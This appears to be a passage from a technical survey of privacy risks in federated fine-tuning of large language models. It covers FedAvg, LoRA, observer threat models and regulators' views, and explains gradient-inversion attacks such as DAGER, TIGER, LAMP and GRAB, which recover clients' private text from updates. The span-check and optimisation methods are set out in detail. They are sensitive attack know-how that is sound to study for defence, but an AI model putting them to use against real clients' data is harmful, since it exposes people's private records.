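# Privacy leakage from federated training of foundation models: data, parameters and architecture

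## How large models are trained across clients, and what each party sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, a hospital or a firm, trains a copy of the model on its private records and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, because what people type and photograph is useful for training, but few would want it copied into a data centre.

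Researchers have since applied the method to foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. Clients compute their updates from private data, so the updates carry traces of it. A large model may itself also be a valuable secret, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect).

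### Why organisations train together

General-purpose models draw on text and pictures from the open internet. Records in medicine, law and finance are harder to collect. In *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) point to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA, and to commercial interest, since a company's data is often an asset it has no reason to give away. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) observes that the total number of patients in health care may be large, but their records are scattered across many health systems.

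Drug discovery is one commercial use of federated training. According to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, a page by Apheris, a company that runs federated training for drug firms, the main public archive of protein structures has more than 240,000 entries, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Pharmaceutical firms have thousands more in their own files and do not want to show them to one another.

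*Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo training. Cross-device training uses many phones or watches that each hold one user's data, while cross-silo training uses a few organizations, such as banks or hospitals, that each hold a lot of data. The number of participants affects privacy because an average over five contributions hides each one much less well than an average over five thousand.

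### Tokens, layers and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. The model's first component is a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension (12,288 in the largest GPT-3).

A stack of transformer layers then processes these vectors. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a small network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer's output, called its activations, is again one vector of length d per token and becomes the next layer's input. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token.

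Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the predictions were, and the gradient lists how much the loss changes with each weight, so a model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of 8 billion numbers. Moving each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry lowers the loss, and training repeats that step. The gradient depends on the text that produced the loss, so anyone who has both the gradient and the model has evidence about the text.

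### One round of FedSGD and one of FedAvg

The simplest algorithm is FedSGD. Suppose that all clients take part, that client k has nₖ examples, and that n is the total over all clients. In round t the server sends out the current weights wₜ. Client k computes gₖ, the average gradient over its own examples at those weights, and returns it. The server then takes one step, with a step size η (the learning rate):

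wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

A client with 300 of 400 examples thus counts three times as much as a client with the other 100. The weighted sum equals the gradient that a single machine would have computed on the pooled data, so keeping the data apart slows training but doesn't change the result. Every step requires a full exchange over the network, which is far too slow for phones.

McMahan and colleagues noticed that each client could take the step itself and the server could average the resulting weights, with the same outcome. Once the algorithm has that form, a client can just as well take many steps before it reports. This is FedAvg. The client starts from wₜ, divides its examples into batches of size B, and for each batch b computes

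w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

where ∇ℓ(w; b) is the gradient of the loss on that batch. With E passes over its data it takes E·nₖ/B steps: 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes make 240. The server averages the clients' final weights wᵏ:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wᵏ

A client may send either its new weights or their difference from wₜ. Both disclose the same information, because the server knows wₜ. In the original experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. Reconstructing the data is also a different task under FedAvg, because each update adds up many gradients computed at intermediate weights that only the client had, whereas FedSGD sends a gradient computed at known weights.

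In the 2016 paper, McMahan and colleagues based their case for privacy on the claim that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first part of that claim still allows an update to contain all of the data. In a footnote, they gave the example of a simple model whose input is a count of the words a user has typed. The non-zero entries of its gradient show exactly which words those were. They expected sums of many gradients from denser models to be harder to attack, but added that attacks were still possible.

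### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Pre-training trains a model from random weights on a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller, specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each client's update is as large as the model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d columns, the correction is the product of a tall thin matrix B (d × r) and a short wide one A (r × d), where the rank r is a small number. An input x then produces

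h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. At d = 12,288 and r = 4, the full matrix has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have 98,304. Applying the method to two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

In federated LoRA, every client already has W₀, so clients and the server exchange only A and B. *FedUMM* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving for a model of images and text with eight simulated clients. Each client sent 0.094 GB per round, against 28.6 GB for full updates. Accuracy on questions about pictures was 80.2% with LoRA and 79.5% with full updates. But a single site training alone with LoRA reached 81.9%, so the experiment is better evidence for the saving in traffic than for any gain from federating. The 94 MB update is also still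 far larger than the few kilobytes of text in a typical batch, so it has ample room to encode that text.

### Three ways to divide the model

In ordinary federated training, including FedSGD, FedAvg and federated LoRA, every client holds the whole model because it needs the weights to compute anything. Sharing the architecture and weights is therefore part of the design, and it counts as a leak only where an owner wants them kept secret. Often nobody does. In the drug firms' network, a contract gives the participating companies ownership of the weights they produce together, and an openly published model was never secret. Secrecy does matter for what Fan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models*, call closed-source models, such as GPT-4, whose developer keeps the architecture, weights and training process confidential. An owner who sends such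 a model to a dozen clients for fine-tuning gives each of them a full copy, and Li and colleagues list model theft among the main risks.

An owner in that position can instead send clients a stand-in for most of the model, usually a compressed version called an emulator, together with the parts they are to train. The clients fine-tune those parts using the stand-in and return them, and the owner inserts them into the real model.

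The remaining option is to split the model by layers, so that each participant holds only one block of layers, called a shard. Participants pass activations forward and gradients back, as in the pipeline training that data centres already use. Su and colleagues sketch a version in which a device runs the early components that encode images, sound and text, and a nearby server runs the heavy transformer blocks. The device keeps the raw data, such as a photograph, and sends the server an intermediate representation of it. They apply differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated noise, at the point where the model is split, but they list the lack of any formal privacy guarantee among the framework's limitations.

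### Four observers

A curious server, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but examines whatever it receives. In the basic algorithms, it receives each client's update separately unless the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

A malicious server alters the model it sends out so that the updates clients return reveal more. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must place some trust in the server.

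A client normally does not see other clients' updates, but it receives the new shared model every round and can compare it with the last one. In a FedSGD federation of two clients, it can subtract its own contribution to recover the other's gradient. In some federations, clients exchange parameters directly without a server, so every client sees what a server would have seen.

The last observer is an outsider watching the network. Encryption hides the contents of messages but not their size or timing.

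*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), guidance from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, tells organisations to assess the risk of an attacker who observes gradients, tracks how the model changes over time, sees a single client's update or manipulates the model. An earlier post from the same unit, CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), adds that attackers can also target the finished model without seeing any of the training.

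The table shows what each of the four observers sees in each of the three arrangements, assuming encrypted links and no secure aggregation. In the stand-in arrangement, the model's owner also owns the server. In the split arrangement, the server holds the layers that the client lacks.

| Arrangement | Observer | Data | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model at every client | Curious server | Each client's update | All | All |
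| | Malicious server | Each client's update, computed on a model the server has altered | All | All |
| | Another client | Combined effect of the others' updates on the shared model | All, by design | All, by design |
| | Outsider | Size and timing of messages | None | Rough number of weights exchanged, from message size |
| Stand-in plus trainable parts | Curious server | Each client's update to the trainable parts | All | All |
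| | Malicious server | The same updates, computed on parts the server has altered | All | All |
| | Another client | Combined effect of the others' updates on the trainable parts | The stand-in and the trainable parts | The stand-in's design, and whatever it shares with the original |
| | Outsider | Size and timing of messages | None | Rough size of the stand-in and the trainable parts |
| Layers split between participants | Curious server | Activations for each of the client's examples | The layers it holds | The layers it holds, and the vector length at the join |
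| | Malicious server | Activations from client layers that it has steered with false gradients | The layers it holds | The layers it holds, and the vector length at the join |
| | Another client | Activations or gradients, if its layers adjoin the other client's | Its own layers | Its own layers, and the vector length at the join |
| | Outsider | Size and timing of messages, batch by batch | None | Hints of the vector length, from message size |

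An entry under "data" is something an observer could use to try to infer private data. Experiments are needed to measure how much private text or how many images an observer can recover from an update or a set of activations.

### The regulators' view of updates

Data protection rules apply to an update if it contains personal data. In June 2025, AEPD and EDPS declined to say in general whether updates do, and warned against assuming that the updates or the resulting models are anonymous. The controller, the organisation legally responsible for the processing, has to assess at the outset of each case whether someone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the parties exchange. If so, the controller needs appropriate safeguards.

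The European report says that reconstructing training data is complicated, works for only a fraction of the data and may not be possible in most cases. In January 2024, CDEI had written in a series with the US standards institute NIST that it is "often possible to extract raw training data from model updates", and illustrated this with near-perfect copies from four different models. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because CDEI was describing what researchers had managed in experiments, while the European report says the difficulty depends on the set-up, which varies a good deal. The European report also says that the local models on clients' devices are especially revealing once they have trained on local data, and that an attacker could reach them on the device, in transit or at the server. The report is a technical briefing and states that it does not represent a policy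 position of the Supervisor.

### How far real use has gone

Federated fine-tuning has had only limited use outside research. Google has long trained next-word prediction for its phone keyboard this way, but the models are tiny by present standards. The best recent example of a large scientific model is OpenFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. In October 2025, Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* described a plan for five drug companies to train the model on their proprietary data while keeping that data secret.

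The work took under ten weeks. Each firm fine-tuned the model inside its own systems and sent out only parameters. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the results for 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of correctly placed drug-like molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of how the molecules meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The joint model also beat every model fine-tuned on one partner's data alone, which justifies the extra work of federating. Four companies have begun a second project, on how tightly small molecules bind to proteins.

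Most research on federated training of language models simulates the clients. *AlignFed* (2026), for instance, used LoRA to fine-tune models of 8 billion parameters across fifty clients, all running on a single graphics processor. Simulation is a reasonable way to study an algorithm, but it means that many "clients" in this literature have never been separate organisations with their own networks and legal teams.

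Federated pre-training is much less developed than fine-tuning. Most clients lack the computing power to train a large model from scratch (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, *Federated Large Language Models*, 2025), so the field has concentrated on fine-tuning. Pre-training experiments from October 2026 are still small. The largest model in the pre-training tests of *FedMIX-P* (2026) had 350 million parameters, and a fifth of the 20 clients took part in each round. Plain FedAvg did badly in these tests, and its loss rose slightly as the models got bigger. More elaborate optimisers did better.

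*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a 600-million-parameter model on public web text across separate computing facilities. With the same number of tokens and steps, centralised training produced a better model in less time. The comparison deliberately matched steps as well as tokens. An earlier federated system, Photon, had outperformed centralised training at equal tokens, but its clients took about eight times as many steps. With 1,000 local steps between exchanges, training took up 95% of each round, so communication was not the main obstacle.

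"Pre-training" can refer to training only part of a model. In *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the clients train only the projector, which connects an image encoder to a language model. The encoder and language model are already trained and stay frozen.

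## Recovering text from one client's gradient

In FedSGD, an honest-but-curious server has the current weights and the gradient that a client computed at those weights. It can therefore check any guess about the client's text by computing the guess's gradient on the same model and comparing it with the client's. Guessing at random is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sentences. Gradient inversion, the task of working out training examples from their gradient, therefore needs a more efficient search. The first methods adjusted a guess gradually until its gradient matched the client's. Later methods use the algebra of the gradient to rule out wrong tokens directly, and they recover far more text.

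### Matching the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the first approach in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* in 2019. The attacker starts with random data x′ and a random label y′, and searches for the pair that minimises

D(∇ℓ(w; x′, y′), g)

where g is the client's gradient and D is a measure of distance, such as the sum of squared differences. The attacker works out how D changes with each number in x′, moves x′ slightly in the direction that lowers D, and repeats this thousands of times. The method suits photographs. A pixel can take almost any brightness, and a picture whose pixels are all slightly wrong is still recognisable.

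Tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to adjust embedding vectors instead and, at the end, replace each one with the nearest entry in the embedding table. A slightly wrong vector may be nearest to an unrelated word. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* that the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point. When they tried the 2019 method on a single Wikipedia sentence, it produced a string of fragments with "mathemat" three times in a row.

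This kind of search finds words more easily than their order because a token's identity outweighs its position in the vectors that the model processes, according to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024). Larger batches make recovery harder because the client averages the gradients of all the sentences in a batch, and the attacker has to fit all those sentences at once.

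Two later methods tried to improve the search. TAG (Deng et al., 2021) adds absolute differences to the squared differences in the distance measure. LAMP (Balunović et al., 2022) alternates between adjusting the vectors and reordering the tokens. It swaps or moves tokens and favors versions that both match the gradient and have a high probability under a second language model.

*DAGER* (2024), which introduced a method of the same name, measured how much these repairs helped. It used ROUGE-1, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how many words the recovered text shares with the original. On GPT-2, an early, small OpenAI language model, LAMP scored 0.73 for a single sentence of a few words, 0.27 for a batch of two sentences and 0.09 for a batch of eight. TAG never scored above 0.08 on the same sentences.

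Both methods did better on BERT, an older Google model often used for classifying text. With a batch of eight, LAMP still recovered about half the words on BERT, but only 13% of the word pairs. In one of its better single-sentence results on GPT-2, LAMP reconstructed "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". A reader could guess from this what the original sentence was about, but the output doesn't reproduce it exactly.

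### The embedding table's gradient lists the words

The server can tell which words a client used from the gradient of the embedding table, without any search. The model looks up only the table rows for tokens in the input. If the word "biopsy" is not in the batch, changing its row has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero. If the word is in the batch, its row almost always has a non-zero gradient. The server can therefore list the client's tokens by reading off the non-zero rows, though this doesn't show how often or in what order they appeared. Melis and colleagues pointed this out in 2019 for a much smaller kind of network.

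Gupta and colleagues built a full attack, FILM, on that list. They had the language model write sentences using only the listed words, then rearranged phrases and words to improve the result. When the batch held one sentence, FILM recovered it almost perfectly. For batches of 16, they repeated the process to recover more sentences, and after 100 repetitions they had matched at least a quarter of the wording, in order, for about a third of the batch. But only 7% of the generated sentences were that close, and an attacker would not know which ones.

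FILM's output can also contain false details, because the language model fills gaps with plausible text. From a batch of 128 sentences from Enron emails, FILM recovered most of a sentence about the removal of the company's finance chief, but changed a loss of $35 million to more than $1 billion.

The list is less clean in models that use the same table for input and output. Such a model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector at a position with that token's row in the embedding table. Write hᵢ for the final vector at position i, and pᵢ(v) for the probability the model gives to token v there. Let tᵢ(v) be 1 if v really was the next token and 0 otherwise. The output side then adds to the gradient for row v an amount proportional to

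Σᵢ (pᵢ(v) − tᵢ(v)) hᵢ

The model gives every token some probability, so this sum is generally non-zero for the whole vocabulary, and the attacker can no longer rely on looking for zero rows. The rows of words that did occur still tend to stand out, because the factor for a correct next token is usually close to −1, while for an unused token it averages around 1 in 50,000. The attacker has to choose a cut-off, which can miss a rare word with a small gradient. This may not be a serious obstacle, since Gupta and colleagues' equations describe a model with a shared table and they report a complete and correct word list for undefended gradients. The problem does not arise when clients train a classifier, because it has a small separate output layer.

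Clients can close this leak by freezing the embedding table, so that they compute and send no gradient for it. Gupta and colleagues found that this barely increased prediction error when training started from a pre-trained model. Perplexity, a measure of that error where lower is better, rose from 11.40 to 11.48 on Wikipedia text. For a model trained from scratch, it rose from 27 to 119. Freezing the table is therefore a sensible precaution in fine-tuning, but other layers also contain the same information.

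### Why a layer's gradient contains its inputs

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Suppose a client's batch has b tokens in total, counted across all its sentences. Stack their vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with b rows and d columns. The layer computes

Y = XW

so that the k-th output for token i is Yᵢₖ = Σⱼ XᵢⱼWⱼₖ. The weight Wⱼₖ affects the k-th output of every token, and it affects token i's output in proportion to Xᵢⱼ. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, which says how much the loss would change if each output changed. Adding up the effects over all tokens gives

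∂ℓ/∂Wⱼₖ = Σᵢ XᵢⱼGᵢₖ, or in matrix form ∂ℓ/∂W = XᵀG

Column k of this matrix is G₁ₖx₁ + G₂ₖx₂ + … + G_bₖx_b, where xᵢ is the vector of token i, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the client's input vectors. The server does not know the weights Gᵢₖ, but it doesn't need them.

A small example shows why. Let d be 3 and let the client have two tokens, with vectors (1,2,0) and (0,1,1). Suppose the rows of G are (1,2,−1) for the first token and (1,−1,2) for the second. The columns of the gradient are then

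- (1,2,0) + (0,1,1) = (1,3,1)
- 2(1,2,0) − (0,1,1) = (2,3,−1)
- −(1,2,0) + 2(0,1,1) = (−1,0,2)

None of the three gradient columns is an input vector, but they all lie in one plane through the origin, where the middle number equals twice the first plus the third. This plane is the span of the two inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The server can work out the plane from the gradient columns alone and then test candidate vectors against it. The vector (1,2,0) passes because 2 = 2×1 + 0, and so does (0,1,1). The vector (1,0,0) fails because 0 is not 2×1 + 0. It lies about 0.82 from the plane, so the server can rule out the corresponding token.

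Suppose there is also a third token with the vector (0,0,1), which is not in the plane, and that it too affects the loss in its own way. The gradient's columns then span all of three-dimensional space, because weighted sums of three independent vectors reach every point in it. The test can therefore no longer rule out any candidate.

In a real model the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The test requires the total number of tokens b to be smaller than d, so that the inputs do not fill the space. It also requires G to have rank b, meaning that no token's row in G is a linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, the gradient's columns span the same space as the input vectors. *DAGER* proves this by adapting an earlier result of Dimitrov and colleagues on simpler networks.

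A token can pass the test without being in the batch, as one with the vector (1,3,1) would in the example. When b is below d, the span has fewer dimensions than the full space, so a randomly chosen vector has zero probability of lying in it. But embeddings are not random and computers round their numbers, so a few wrong tokens pass in practice.

### From words to sentences with DAGER

DAGER applies this test to the attention step, which begins by multiplying each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce its query, key and value. The attack uses the gradient for the query matrix and has two stages.

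The attacker first goes through the whole vocabulary. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token and, in some models, its position, so the attacker can compute every possible vector. The attacker then measures each vector's distance from the span of the first layer's gradient and keeps the tokens for which that distance is close to zero. In one GPT-2 test with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, this reduced the possible opening words from about 50,000 to fewer than 300.

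The first stage gives a list of words without showing which belong to the same sentence. Suppose a client's batch contains "The dog barked" and "A cat slept". The attacker learns that sentences begin with "The" or "A" and continue with "dog" or "cat", but does not yet know whether the batch contains "The dog" or "The cat".

The attacker can settle this using the second layer, because by then attention has mixed information from earlier words into each vector. The vector for "dog" after "The" differs from the one for "dog" after "A". The attacker runs each possible opening through the first layer and checks whether the result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. "The dog" and "A cat" pass, while "The cat" and "A dog" fail. The attacker then adds a word to each opening that passed, tests again, and continues until nothing can be added. In the GPT-2 test with 391 tokens, the second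 check narrowed the opening words to the 32 correct ones.

Building a sentence word by word takes far fewer checks than testing every complete sentence. With 32 possible words at each of 20 positions, there are about 10³⁰ complete sentences, but keeping 32 partial sentences at each step and trying 32 continuations for each takes about 20,000 checks. This works only for decoders, such as GPT and Llama, where a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens. In an encoder such as BERT, each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences. DAGER limits that search by estimating each sentence's length, keeping only the most likely tokens and testing at most ten million combinations.

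Unlike LAMP, the attack does not need the client's labels, the sentence lengths or a second model to score how natural the text sounds. It also works without the gradient of the embedding table, so freezing the table does not stop it.

### What DAGER recovered

*DAGER* reports tests on GPT-2, BERT and several of Meta's Llama models. Most of the text came from three collections of short sentences: CoLA (example sentences from linguistics, mostly 4 to 9 words), SST-2 (film-review phrases of 4 to 13 words) and Rotten Tomatoes (film-review sentences of 10 to 27 words). On GPT-2 with batches of up to eight, where LAMP had mostly failed, DAGER's ROUGE-1 was at least 0.99 on all three collections. The table gives ROUGE-1 for larger batches, with each score averaged over 100 batches.

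| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (d = 768): CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096): CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| 128 | 0.303 | 0.137 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.997 |

The paper reports exact recovery of batches of up to 128 with ROUGE above 0.99. This holds for Llama-2, except that two of the twelve scores fall slightly short. On GPT-2, recovery is almost perfect until the number of tokens approaches 768 and then collapses, first for Rotten Tomatoes because its sentences are longest. The token limit for Llama-2 is more than five times higher, so the larger model leaks more. Recovering a batch of 128 Rotten Tomatoes sentences from Llama-2 took about five hours on one graphics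 processor, which is slow but feasible for someone who wants the data.

Length alone does not prevent recovery. In a single experiment with legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to 512 tokens, DAGER recovered the full text from GPT-2, while LAMP scored 0.10. DAGER also works when the client trains the model to predict the next token. Its scores stayed above 0.99, though it misses the last token of each sentence because no prediction depends on that token and it leaves no trace in the gradient.

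Encoders resisted the attack better than decoders. DAGER recovered text from BERT almost perfectly for one or two sentences, but with eight its ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.37 on Rotten Tomatoes to 0.74 on SST-2. The gradient still contained the necessary information, but the search through whole sentences was too large.

*DAGER* concludes that, without proper defences, receiving a decoder's gradient is "essentially equivalent to receiving the client data directly". That seems right for a small batch. The paper's claim that practical batches almost always have fewer tokens than d is more doubtful. Film-review sentences are short, but eight clinical notes of 600 tokens each total 4,800 tokens, which exceeds d for Llama-2, though not for a model as wide as the largest GPT-3. When clients train only LoRA adapters, the token limit is the adapter's rank r instead of d, and r is usually far smaller.

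### Noise, rounding and TIGER

DAGER tests whether a distance is practically zero, which makes it fragile. If a client adds a little random noise to each number in its gradient, the gradient's columns no longer lie exactly in the span of the inputs. They span the whole space, and the server has to decide which directions come from the inputs rather than the noise.

*DAGER* includes an early attempt to handle this, which averages the distances over several layers and assumes a fixed number of meaningful directions. With one Rotten Tomatoes sentence and GPT-2, ROUGE-1 was 0.74 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, 0.21 at 0.0001 and 0.06 at 0.0005. The model's accuracy fell substantially only at 0.001, from more than 87% to below 80%.

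Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the pass-or-fail test with a gradual one. Their attack starts from random vectors and moves them towards the spans. For a vector z, it minimises

Σₗ dist(zₗ/‖zₗ‖, Sₗ)²

where zₗ is what z has become when it enters layer l, Sₗ is the span of that layer's gradient, and dist is the distance between the two. Dividing by the length ‖zₗ‖ stops the search from cheating by shrinking the vector to nothing. The sum covers the first 15 layers, so a weak signal in any one of them can still contribute. At the end, the attack replaces each vector with the most similar token in the vocabulary.

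This method returns to the gradual adjustment used in 2019, but the attacker now only has to find vectors that lie in the right spans, rather than reproduce the whole gradient. With a decoder, the attacker can work from left to right, one token at a time. A penalty on opening words that resemble those already found keeps it from recovering the same sentence repeatedly.

Kalikman and colleagues tested decoders with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the average ROUGE-1 over ten batches for different amounts of noise.

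| Passages in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.941 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.898 | 0.496 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.929 | 0.422 | 0.278 |
| 8 | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.278 | 0.194 |

The abstract's claim of robustness to noise rests mainly on the first row. With eight short passages, the attacker recovered about a fifth of the words under the largest amount of noise. Yet this much noise had almost no effect on how well Gemma learned in a separate fine-tuning test, so a client that set its noise level by watching accuracy might well choose one that protects very little.

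In the same experiments, DAGER scored between 0.86 and 0.94 without noise and zero with any noise. These results look worse than those in DAGER's own paper because Kalikman and colleagues kept the strict first-layer threshold, whereas the noise test in *DAGER* used the version that averages over layers. Kalikman and colleagues also describe their results as the first successful reconstructions under differential privacy, but they added plain random noise and stated no formal limit on how much information could still leak, so the experiment is no evidence against a properly calibrated guarantee.

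Rounding has a similar effect to noise. Many systems store gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. With BF16 gradients, TIGER's ROUGE-1 on Gemma fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and DAGER's fell to zero. The *DAGER* paper, however, reports scores above 0.99 for Llama-3.1 8B at 16-bit precision. The damage from rounding evidently depends on the model and on what is rounded.

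The gain is larger on encoders, which Kalikman and colleagues tested using EmbeddingGemma-300M, a small Google model that turns text into vectors for search. On an encoder, the attack has to adjust all the tokens together, and it tends to recover the same sentence several times. The researchers added a second condition, which requires the recovered vectors to also account for every direction in the gradient's span. This raised ROUGE-1 from 0.41 to 0.72 in a test with four passages.

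With 16 passages, TIGER scored 0.60 and LAMP scored 0.23, but the smallest amount of noise cut TIGER's score to 0.22, which removed its advantage. The attack recovered word order less well in longer texts. For a single 256-token passage, it found 64% of the words but only 26% in the right order.

TIGER shares DAGER's main limit, that the total number of tokens must stay below d. It also assumes the attacker knows how many sentences the batch contains and how long each is.

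### The objection from Toronto

Wang and Li argue in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that this danger is overstated. Their case begins with a mistake they found in other researchers' code.

Many models are trained with dropout, which randomly sets a fraction of the model's internal values, often a tenth, to zero at each step to discourage it from memorising details. Dropout is switched off when the model is in use. Wang and Li inspected published attack code and found that LAMP and several attacks on images had computed the client's gradient with dropout off. A real client would have it on, so its gradient would depend on random choices that the server does not receive.

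With the corrected code, LAMP recovered less text from BERT on a handful of examples, and most of what it still recovered was isolated words. For one film-review sentence, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.74 to 0.33 at a dropout rate of 0.1. For a shorter linguistics example, it fell from 0.90 to 0.80 at the same rate and to 0.50 at a rate of 0.3.

They then attacked the weight changes that clients send under FedAvg, with dropout off again to isolate the effect. LAMP could reconstruct "julie felt hot" perfectly from BERT's gradient but got nothing useful from the change in weights, even when the client had trained on only that sentence for one step. They concluded that there is "no immediate need to develop a dedicated defense mechanism", and recommended longer texts, larger batches and more local epochs (passes over the client's data) for extra protection.

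The criticism of the code is sound and useful, but the conclusion goes much further than the experiments, which tested only one attack on text. The weight-change result for one training step should have raised doubts about that conclusion. After one step of plain gradient descent, the change in weights is the gradient multiplied by the negative learning rate, so a server that knows the learning rate can recover the gradient by division. If LAMP succeeds with the gradient but fails with the weight change, the problem is in how the attack uses its input, because both inputs contain the same information.

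Dropout makes the text harder to recover, but an attacker can work around it. Feng and colleagues designed an attack called GRAB that guesses which values the client dropped, then adjusts that guess and the candidate text together so that the resulting gradient matches the client's. Between rounds of adjustment, it rearranges the words it has found.

On BERT with dropout on and the embedding table frozen, GRAB achieved a ROUGE-1 of 0.88 for single sentences from CoLA, against 0.77 when the attack ignored dropout. For batches of 32, it still achieved about 0.55. LAMP scored 0.76 on single sentences under the same conditions, so an ordinary dropout rate gives short texts only modest protection, even against an attack that ignores it. Raising the rate is not practical, because at 0.4 the model learned nothing useful and GRAB still recovered a large part of the text.

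The argument about several local epochs fares worse against DAGER. Each training step on a client adds another gradient of the form XᵀG to the total. The inputs to the first layer are embeddings, which stay the same as long as the embedding table does, so the first layer's change after all the steps is

−Xᵀ(ηG₁ + ηG₂ + …)

where η is the learning rate and X now contains all the tokens the client trained on. This is still a set of weighted sums of the same input vectors, and the span check works as before. In the second layer the inputs drift a little as the first layer's weights change, so the check becomes approximate there.

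*DAGER* tested this on GPT-2 with a client that trained on 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences for ten epochs in batches of four, or 40 steps. The recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.95, and doubling the number of epochs changed it only to 0.96. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 0.84, as expected if drift in the second layer is the problem. More epochs therefore give poor protection when the client has little data.

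A larger model makes LAMP's search harder, but it makes a span check easier, because a wider model has more dimensions outside the span of the client's token embeddings. Wang and Li also thought that larger models were safer, because LAMP did worse on GPT-2 than on BERT.

Part of the objection still holds. Feng and colleagues dealt with dropout only for a single gradient and only in encoders, and *DAGER* reports no test with dropout. GPT-2 normally applies dropout to the embeddings, which would shift the vectors used in the first-layer check. A client that trains for several epochs with dropout on, as in an ordinary fine-tuning run, is a harder target than either paper considered.

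Training on more local data before each report protects against these particular attacks more reliably than dropout or extra epochs do. Under FedAvg, b counts every token the client has trained on since its last report, however small its batches were. A hospital that trains on 10,000 clinical notes before reporting would exceed the limit of any current model many times over. If it reported after every few notes, it could stay below the limit and expose their full text.

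## Recovering text from a sum over many sentences or clients

The gradient of a few sentences reveals most of their text, but real updates often combine many more sentences. A client may train on hundreds before sending its update, and the other clients see only the shared model, which averages everyone's contributions. DAGER, the best attack of 2024, fails once the number of tokens in the sum exceeds the hidden dimension d, so large sums looked fairly safe. Two attacks from 2026 try to overcome that limit, and one of them needs only what an ordinary client receives.

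### Why the span check fails above d

DAGER finds a client's tokens by checking which embedding vectors lie in the span of a layer's gradient. Four clients with 32 sentences of 16 tokens each contribute a total of 2,048 tokens, but the vectors in a small model such as GPT-2 have only 768 entries. The gradient's columns then span the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary passes the check.

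*DAGER* partly remedies this by keeping only the d − 20 strongest directions in the gradient, so it can still reject some wrong tokens. This is why the attack on GPT-2 scored 0.30 rather than zero on 128 of the short CoLA sentences. The remedy helped little with longer sentences, although the attack scored 0.44 on 64 film-review sentences when used on a larger GPT-2 with longer vectors.

How much text an attack recovers depends on the number of sentences as well as the number of tokens. Kalikman and colleagues tested their attack, TIGER, on slightly noisy gradients that always covered 128 tokens. It scored 0.91 when the tokens formed one passage and 0.40 when they formed eight.

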